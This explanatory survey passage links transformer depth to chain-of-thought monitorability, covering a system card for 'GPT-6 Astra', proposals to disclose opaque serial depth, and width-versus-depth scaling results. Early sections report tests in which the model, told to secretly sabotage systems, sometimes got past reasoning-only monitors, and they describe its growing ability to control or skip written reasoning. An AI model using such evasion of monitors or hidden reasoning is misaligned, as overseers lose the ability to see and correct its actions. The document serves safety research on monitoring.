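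OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A second model read Astra's chains of thought and tried to answer questions about Astra's behaviour, such as whether a hint had influenced an answer. It did worse than it had with Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought that often left out the evidence. Most of the gap closed when Astra wrote more. A monitor that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol.

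Astra was also much better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models problems to solve and told them how to write their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words or alternating upper and lower case. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In one case, Astra filled its reasoning with a description of a sunlit desk, as instructed, and still answered the question correctly.

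In tests where OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage its systems, the model sometimes got past monitors that read only its chain of thought, but almost never got past a specialised monitor that could also see its actions. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text. When a task requires long written reasoning, that reasoning should therefore still be visible, but Astra can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning out.

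*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tried to measure the length of task, in human working time, at which Astra succeeds half the time without writing any reasoning. It estimates that this is probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 tests, so the researchers added imaginary longer tests and assumed it would fail them all. Without those, the estimate based on short-answer tests was two and a half hours.

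The improvement was especially large on some multi-step tasks. In a test of following links from one item to the next, accuracy rose from 63% for GPT-5.5 to 100%. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers behind NLS depth, who found it "extremely concerning" that Astra could apparently solve hard competition maths without writing out its reasoning.

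### Did the loop cause it?

OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architecture did not cause the increase in Astra's control over its chain of thought. That control rose during reinforcement learning, along with Astra's ability to do tasks without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's statement doesn't cover the second ability, which is where greater depth would be most likely to help.

Pachocki's figure is consistent with a real increase in depth. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. At the historical rate of growth, even a doubling would take three to four years. They think depth plausibly contributed to the decline in monitorability, but say the cause is unclear.

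Depth is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The time-horizon researchers also found that adding 500 meaningless counting tokens to the prompt raised Astra's score on competition maths by 12 percentage points. In a standard transformer, such tokens let the model compute more in parallel but add almost no depth. If Astra's loops share keys and values, however, each extra token could also add depth. Researchers would need to know how the loop works to tell whether this happens.

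### Proposals to disclose or limit depth

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks AI companies to report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models and have outsiders verify the figures. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Redwood wants to include prototypes because abandoning an architecture is cheaper before a company has built products on it.

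Companies would also share evidence about how well monitoring works on these models, perhaps every six months, and let outside experts run their own tests. Finally, they would publish a policy covering which architectures they consider risky, how they weigh performance against monitoring, and what test results would persuade them that a risky design was safe to use.

The most obvious objection is that architectures are trade secrets. Redwood accepts that companies would have to give up some intellectual property and argues that the public interest justifies it. Its proposal limits how much they would reveal. Verifiers could interview employees without seeing the design, as long as staff had a way to report false statements. A company could also publish its depth only as a multiple of an open-weight model's.

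Another objection is that depth may be the wrong thing to track. If training caused most of the change in Astra, a report on its depth would not have shown it. Redwood therefore suggests that companies also measure what models can do without writing out their reasoning, and compare it with their overall ability. These measurements could be too low, because a model might not perform as well as it can without a chain of thought. Testers may have to fine-tune it first, but too much fine-tuning could teach it abilities it didn't have. Testers also can't take the measurements until the model exists.

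Some researchers would go beyond disclosure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent architectures, so that people can still follow a model's reasoning by reading it. Sheffield and colleagues would prefer companies not to build models with high opaque serial depth. If that is unrealistic, they want companies at least to avoid large groups of agents that communicate through activations. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard and said it would need careful technical specifications and political will.

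OpenAI has not ruled out relying on other methods. Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that Pachocki thinks the company will have to extend chain-of-thought monitoring, combine it with monitoring of activations, or get models to write more. The system card says OpenAI will not accept a further decline beyond some limit without new evidence that its models are aligned, but doesn't specify the limit.

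A numerical cap on depth would be easier to set for some designs than for others. A model that takes 1,000 latent steps would be hundreds of times deeper than today's ordinary models, so almost any cap would exclude it. But a model that runs 60 layers twice is about as deep as an ordinary 120-layer model, so a cap that banned one would also ban the other.

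## What a different shape costs in capability

Making a model wider and shallower should reduce the overlap between unrelated features and limit how much reasoning the model can do without writing it down. Whether this is practical depends on how much worse the model gets when its ratio of width to depth falls outside the usual range, which is about 30 to 140 in the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 2 and Gemma 2 models.

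### Early results on shape

Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that, with the parameter count fixed, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a width of 1,600.

Levine and colleagues (2020) qualified this with a theory in which the best depth for a large model grows only as the logarithm of its width. If so, doubling the width from 4,096 to 8,192 would justify only about 8% more layers. Tay and colleagues (2021) found that shape had little effect on pretraining loss but a strong effect on performance after fine-tuning. Their deeper, narrower designs performed as well as T5-base, a standard model, while using half as many parameters.

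### Models that vary width and depth separately

Most scaling studies have used models with similar ratios of width to depth. For *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) trained 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters, 3 to 80 layers and widths from 256 to 3,072, each on 350 billion tokens of text. At the larger sizes, they trained one model of ordinary shape, one wide and one deep. They divided the learning rate by the width times the square root of the depth, because a single learning rate would have suited some shapes better than others.

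For the same number of operations, the deeper models reached a lower loss, and the models ranked in the same order on four collections of web text. Benchmark accuracy also rose with depth. The clearest comparison is between three models with about 1 billion parameters, which had 8, 18 and 36 layers and widths of 2,560, 1,792 and 1,280. Shape is nearly the only difference between them, but the vocabulary matrices take up about 258 million parameters in the widest model and 129 million in the deepest, so the deepest has more parameters left for its layers.

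The result changed when McLeish and colleagues counted processor time instead of operations, and the wider models reached a given loss sooner. The least efficient shapes, which were very deep and narrow, needed about 50% more operations than the best shape and over 200% more processor time.

The time comparison depends on how the researchers divided the work among processors. They used tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's matrices among several processors and works best when the matrices are large. They did not use pipeline parallelism, which gives different layers to different processors, and they warn that the comparison may not hold for developers who do.

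In the first version of the paper, McLeish and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss with separate terms for width, depth, total parameters and training tokens. The best ratio of width to depth rose slowly as the training budget grew by many orders of magnitude. They advised developers who are unsure to err on the side of making a model too wide rather than too narrow. The later version drops this formula and compares the trained models directly.

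In very wide models, with a width about 256 times the depth or more, the loss sometimes jumped during training. The researchers restarted some of these runs with more cautious settings and got them to 350 billion tokens, but most of the extreme models became unstable again after that.

### Does the best ratio change with size?

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine the inverse-width and inverse-depth laws into one formula:

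loss = a/d + b/L + c/D^(1/3) + a constant.

Here D is the number of training tokens. At a fixed parameter count N, the depth must be N/(12d²), so the part of the loss that depends on shape is

a/d + 12bd²/N.

This is smallest when a/d is twice b/L, which happens at

d/L = a/(2b).

The fit to 235 training results from DeepMind's Chinchilla models gives a = 381 ± 8 and b = 2.98 ± 0.21, so the best ratio is about 64. The fit to six Pythia models gives a = 539 ± 52 and b = 7.26 ± 1.11, so the best ratio is about 37.

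The loss changes slowly near the best ratio. Liu and Gore report that any ratio from about 20 to 180 adds less than 5% to the reducible loss, the part that more parameters or data could remove. Their own Chinchilla coefficients give an increase closer to 7% at both ends of that range, which is still small.

If the formula is right, the best ratio stays the same as models grow. Two other studies from 2026 conclude that it changes, but in opposite directions. *The Depth Delusion* concludes that width should grow much faster than depth. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained models of 152 shapes at 12 sizes and found that the best depth grows as the 0.46 power of the parameter count, which leaves width to grow as only the 0.27 power.

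The table shows what each result implies for a developer with 1,000 times as much computing power. The last two rows assume that training data grows in proportion to parameters.

| Study | Increase in depth | Increase in width |
|---|---|---|
| *The Depth Delusion* | 2.3 times | 10.5 times |
| Liu and Gore | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| Sun and colleagues | 4.9 times | 2.5 times |

Sun and colleagues' models had at most 50 million parameters, used single bytes as tokens and had a context window of only 256 bytes, so the trend may not continue in larger models.

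The main evidence in *The Depth Delusion* comes from much larger models. One with 64 layers and 6.38 billion parameters had a loss 0.12 nats higher than one with 32 layers and 6.86 billion. An extra 0.12 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural) means the model gives the correct token about 11% less probability on average. By the usual parameter formula, the deeper model would have a width of about 2,900 and the shallower one about 4,200. The Chinchilla fit predicts almost no difference between them, and the Gemstones results favour the deeper shape, though at smaller sizes. The gap could come from learning rates that suited the shallower model better, so this one pair is weak evidence that deep models are worse in general.

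Sun and colleagues also measured how strongly each model's output responds to small changes in its input. At every size from 10 million parameters up, models with lower loss were less sensitive to these changes, and the correlation between loss and sensitivity was at least 0.95. At 1 million and 1.6 million parameters, the two were almost unrelated. Choosing a shape for performance might therefore also make a model less sensitive to small disturbances, but the researchers changed the input and did not steer the models.

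### Why average loss can hide a cost

The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens don't require several steps of reasoning. Suppose one token in 100 does, and a shallow model's loss on those tokens is 0.5 nats higher. The average loss would rise by only 0.005 nats, which is easy to miss, but the model would give the correct token about 39% less probability on the tokens that need reasoning.

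The best shape can also depend on what the model is trained on. McLeish and colleagues cite Henighan and colleagues (2020), who found that the best ratio of width to depth for models trained on mathematics was about 5. A model with 1.2 billion parameters and that ratio would have about 160 layers and a width of 800. A developer who chose a shape by its loss on ordinary web text would pick a far shallower model.

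Petty and colleagues tested the effect of depth on composition in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (2023). They built three sets of models, with 41 million, 134 million and 374 million parameters per model. Within each set, the deeper models were narrower to keep the parameter count the same. They trained the models to predict text, then fine-tuned them on tasks that require combining familiar words and structures in new ways.

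The deeper models did better on these tasks, and their lower loss on ordinary text did not fully explain the advantage. But the benefit of each additional layer shrank quickly. Petty and colleagues concluded that developers could make transformers shallower than usual without giving up much performance.

The puzzle experiments of Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest a larger effect on multi-step reasoning. When run without latent reasoning steps, their eight-layer model was more than twice as accurate as a two-layer model with the same number of parameters. But the models were trained with those steps, so the shallow ones might have done better if trained to answer directly.

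Results from larger models come from less controlled comparisons. McLeish and colleagues cite two that favor depth. In the Gemma 2 report, the deeper of two 9-billion-parameter models did slightly better on benchmarks, but the report gives few details. In a 2025 study of models that combine attention with another kind of layer, a deep 1.5-billion-parameter model matched or beat some models with 3 and 7 billion. However, Brown and colleagues (2022) found tasks on which shallow models beat deeper ones with the same number of parameters.

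### What extra layers allow

Some questions require steps in a fixed order. To name the mother of the director of *Jaws* without writing out the intermediate step, a model has to retrieve "Steven Spielberg" in one layer before a later layer can look up his mother. A wider layer can look up more facts at once, but not a fact that depends on a result it doesn't have yet.

Some tasks that involve searching don't need depth, though. In Peng and colleagues' small models, a single layer could find the example most similar to a query and copy its label without error. More layers helped only when the models had to average the labels of two examples.

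Liu and colleagues suggest that extra layers in a large language model enlarge existing groups of layers, each with its own function. If so, removing a few layers from a deep model would mostly reduce the averaging of errors within each group, and the loss would rise gradually. Removing more could leave too few layers for all the functions, and the model might then fail at particular tasks. It isn't known how many layers a language model needs to avoid this.

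Width can't make up for missing depth indefinitely. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) analysed simplified transformers that learn a numerical rule from examples in the prompt. When only the width increased, the loss stopped falling at a level set by the depth, and width set the limit in the same way when only the depth increased. In their theory, the best depth grows as a power of the width, with an exponent that depends on how unevenly strength is spread among the features in the data. Peng and colleagues found that the data mattered much less in models with the ordinary softmax attention that language models use.

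### Speed and hardware

A model has to finish each layer before it can start the next, so extra layers add to the time it takes to produce a token. Suppose a processor needs 1 millisecond to read 1.2 billion parameters from memory, plus a fixed 0.02 milliseconds to start each layer. A 12-layer model of that size would take 1.24 milliseconds per token, a 24-layer model 1.48 and a 96-layer model 2.92. With slower memory, the relative differences in speed between the three models would be smaller.

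Wider, shallower models usually have an advantage when a model is split across several processors. With tensor parallelism, the processors exchange results in every layer, so a model with half as many layers needs half as many exchanges, though each is larger. Pipeline parallelism can keep all the processors busy when there are many texts to process, but each text still has to pass through the layers in order.

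A phone usually runs the whole model on one chip, so it gains less from width. Its limits are mainly memory and the time to read the weights. *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (2026) finds that the best design always uses up the tightest budget, whether that is memory, the time to read a prompt or the time to produce a token. Depth is then inversely proportional to the square of the width, as it is at a fixed parameter count.

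When memory is limited, a narrow model also uses less of it to store its vocabulary. Meta's smallest MobileLLM, designed for phones in 2024, has about 125 million parameters, 30 layers and a width of 576. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and one matrix for both input and output, the vocabulary takes about 18 million parameters, or 15% of the total. Doubling the width while keeping the same total would raise that to 29% and leave fewer parameters for the layers.

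### Reshaping a model with 1.2 billion parameters

Suppose a developer wants to change the shape of Pythia 1.4B from 24 layers and a width of 2,048 to 12 layers and a width of about 2,900. Both shapes have about 1.2 billion parameters outside the vocabulary matrices. If the model does not store more features, the average squared overlap between unrelated directions falls by 29%, and the typical overlap falls from 0.022 to 0.019. For a text of 32,768 tokens, the opaque serial depth falls from 1,824 steps to 960, according to the formula of Sheffield and colleagues.

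The two fits by Liu and Gore give an estimate of how this change affects the loss. With the Chinchilla coefficients, the extra width lowers the loss by 381/2,048 − 381/2,896, or 0.054 nats. Having fewer layers raises it by 2.98/12 − 2.98/24, or 0.124 nats. The net increase is 0.07 nats. The next table compares this shape and others of the same size with the original 24-layer shape.

| Layers | Width | d ÷ L | Change in loss, Chinchilla fit | Change in loss, Pythia fit |
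|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4,096 | 683 | +0.28 | +0.78 |
| 12 | 2,896 | 241 | +0.07 | +0.23 |
| 24 | 2,048 | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| 48 | 1,448 | 30 | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| 96 | 1,024 | 11 | +0.09 | +0.04 |

The 12-layer shape increases the loss by 0.07 ± 0.01 nats according to the Chinchilla fit and by 0.23 ± 0.05 nats according to the Pythia fit. These error ranges assume that the errors in the coefficients are independent. The two estimates differ by much more than their stated errors, so the real uncertainty must be larger. The Chinchilla fit is more reliable because it uses far more results. An increase of 0.07 nats lowers the probability of the correct token by about 7% on average, and an increase of 0.23 nats lowers it by about 20%.

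Both fits may overstate how much worse shallow models perform. The Chinchilla fit predicts a gap of 0.29 nats between the 6-layer model and the 48-layer GPT-2 that Kaplan and colleagues compared. The 3% gap they reported is less than 0.1 nats for a model with a loss between 2 and 3. Few of the models used to make the fits had such extreme shapes, so predictions for these shapes are extrapolations.

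Making up for even a 0.07-nat increase in loss would take much more training data. By the Chinchilla fit, a developer who had planned to train on 44 billion tokens, the most efficient amount for a model of this size, would need about 95 billion. A developer who had planned on 300 billion would need about 1.6 trillion, because additional data helps less and less. Widening the 12-layer model would be a poor solution, since it would need a width of about 6,200 and 5.5 billion parameters to match the original. By the Pythia fit, no width would be enough. The increases in data are still far smaller than the 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute for models with sparse weights.

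The estimate leaves out several practical differences. With two separate vocabulary matrices, as in Pythia, the wider model needs 291 million parameters for its vocabulary instead of 206 million. With ordinary attention, it stores 29% fewer numbers per token while generating text, so long texts take less memory. Its width-to-depth ratio of 241 is also close to the ratio at which McLeish and colleagues had trouble keeping training stable.

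The estimate also doesn't show which abilities the model would lose. If the 12-layer model did worse mainly on problems with several dependent steps, it could recover some of that ability by writing out its reasoning, which a developer who chose the shape for easier monitoring would want. Looping the layers would restore the depth, but it would also restore the hidden reasoning. To find out how much capability the change loses, and where, the developer would have to train both shapes with separately tuned learning rates and test them on multi-step problems, with and without a chain of thought.
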